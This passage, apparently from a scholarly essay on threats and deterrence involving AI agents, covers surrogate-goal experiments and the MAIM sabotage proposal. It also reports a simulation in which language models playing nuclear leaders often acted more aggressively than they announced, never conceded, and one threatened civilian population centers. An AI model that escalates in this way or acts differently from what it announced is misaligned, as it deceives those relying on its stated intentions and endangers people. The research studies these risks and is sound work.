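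*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a businessman, Bob, whose AI agent makes decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Suppose Bob has told his agent to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to herself and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob is unharmed. But Alice has to believe that the agent cares about the burned money, or she will go back to threatening to run the advertisements.

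Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, give a two-sided example. Two countries want the same desert, and each leaves the decision to a representative, who either demands the desert or refrains. By default both have armies, so two demands mean war. The countries could instead agree to send no armies, while instructing their representatives to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The payoffs to the first and second country are:

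| Choices | With armies | Without armies, as the representatives score them | Without armies, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same payoffs with or without armies, so they should make the same choices. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, and they clash one time in sixteen. Each country's expected payoff is then 0.75 with armies and 1 without them. The countries don't need to know how often their representatives would clash, because without armies each is better off by 4 when they do and no worse off otherwise. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, meaning that it leaves nobody worse off however the representatives play.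 Each country must make its instructions depend on the other's, since a country that kept its army could invade one that had none.

This solution requires the representatives to behave as if a harmless clash were a war. If they secretly care about the real result, they will make more demands. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* discusses another difficulty, private information. Alice may not know how much the agent minds each threat, and Bob may not know which threat suits her better, so he may choose a substitute that she ignores.

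Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios that each contained an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. They compared four methods:

1. They explained the surrogate goal in the model's instructions.
2. They trained the model further on examples so that it would answer both kinds of threat alike.
3. They had the model detect a substitute threat, translate it into the ordinary one, and answer the translation in a separate session that never mentioned surrogate goals.
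4. They used the same three steps, with extra training for the translation.

Further training and a three-step method worked about equally well, and both did far better than instructions alone. The three-step method had the fewest side effects on other tasks. These results show that a model can respond to two threats in the same way, but not that a real extortionist would accept the substitute. The further training used GPT-3.5, which is now an old model.

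Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that players can make safe Pareto improvements in more games if they can also pay each other. In one variant of Chicken, an agreement that includes such payments raises each driver's payoff in a crash from −9 to −2 and makes no other outcome worse for either.

A surrogate goal limits the damage from threats without making them less coercive, since Alice is as likely as before to drive Bob out of the market.

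### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne tested how three language models make threats and whether they carry them out. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, 18 against each other and 3 against copies of themselves. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides chose their actions at the same time, and the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

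| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Actions that matched the announcement | 72–75% | 72–75% | 50% |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

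Payne examined 268 nuclear-level actions, including threats and attacks, and found that the opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of them. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Most of the threats that deterred an opponent came from models that had already shown they would act.

At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. At the middle levels, 70 per cent of the time it acted more aggressively than it had announced, which is the reverse of bluffing. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side rated the other's threats as highly credible, but the game still reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and was over by the seventh.

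GPT-5.2 was restrained when there was no deadline, and its opponents took advantage of this. When it faced defeat by a fixed turn, it became far more aggressive. Both of its all-out wars resulted from simulated accidents, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and, in the other, a large but limited nuclear campaign that it described as restricted to military targets. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, and in another game it threatened to launch its weapons at the enemy's "population centers". A government that sincerely made this threat would have the intention that defenders of the wrongful intentions principle condemn.

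The rules explain some of this aggression. The side that escalated further gained territory, so a model that made a concession would usually lose territory, and no real people died when it attacked. The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, which makes it less surprising that Gemini, playing that leader, called its unpredictability a tool. Payne replied that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles. But he acknowledged that 21 games were too few for firm statistical conclusions, and that he couldn't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. He has published his code and results, so other researchers can repeat the games with the newer models released since then.

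Payne cites earlier studies that also found aggressive behaviour. In one from 2024, several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts, and in another, models were more aggressive than national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. His own results suggest that a model's past restraint is poor evidence of what it will do under pressure. This weakens the case that rivals could reliably predict an AI agent's threats, at least if they have to judge it by its behaviour.

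### Deterring bids for AI dominance

States might also threaten each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to gain dominance by building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, its rivals could sabotage the project. Each state would expect this and hold back. They compare MAIM to mutual assured destruction and deny that they are recommending attacks, just as people who analysed nuclear deterrence were not recommending nuclear war. But they go beyond describing the arrangement and suggest ways to make it stable.

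Unlike retaliation after a nuclear attack, sabotaging an unfinished AI project could still prevent the outcome that the threatening state fears. In Schelling's terms, the threat of sabotage is closer to a warning, because the state would have its own reasons to carry it out. The paradoxes therefore don't arise if the sabotage would be proportionate and harm few civilians, but they could arise if the state had to threaten something much worse.

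MAIM relies on a range of measures, from covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks as a last resort. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI could improve surveillance and make covert sabotage harder, and that developers could protect their projects against cyberattacks. States might then have only missile strikes left to threaten, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

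Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival became dominant and 1,000 in a war. A cyberattack with a 1 per cent risk of war has an expected loss of 10, so the state's threat to launch one is believable. A missile strike with a 20 per cent risk has an expected loss of 200, so the state would do better to let its rival's project continue. But a state that expected to lose 300 under its rival's dominance would strike. The rival can't be sure which kind of state it faces, so it may assume the threat is empty and press ahead, and the resulting strike could start a war.

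### Training a system to carry out a threat

A developer who trains an AI agent to carry out a harmful threat resembles Kavka's good man who corrupts himself, except that the developer changes the agent rather than himself. If the agent has no moral character to lose, this is more like building a retaliation machine than self-corruption. If it has one, the developer has corrupted someone else, which was Farrell's complaint about supporters of deterrence.

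Training can also change an agent in ways the developer did not intend. In the surrogate goal experiments, further training had strong undesirable side effects in some tests. A developer who relied on Kavka's defence of self-corruption would therefore have to show that the trained agent had not also become more dangerous in other situations.

The developer who selects the threat and trains the agent to carry it out has the wrongful intention, as does a client who knowingly orders such an agent. Gemini's threat against cities differs because Payne gave the model a role and a set of possible actions but did not tell it to threaten civilians, so it would be hard to attribute the intention to him or to Gemini's developers. If someone gave such a model real weapons without checking what it would threaten, McMahan's principle about risk would explain the fault better than the wrongful intentions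 principle.

Whether the model itself can have the intention depends on what intentions are. Kavka's test for the intentions of nations is based only on abilities, plans and likely conduct, so an AI agent could pass it whether or not the agent has a mind. But on Grisez's view, an agent that makes no free choices could not be guilty of a wrongful intention, though the people who decided to use it still could be.
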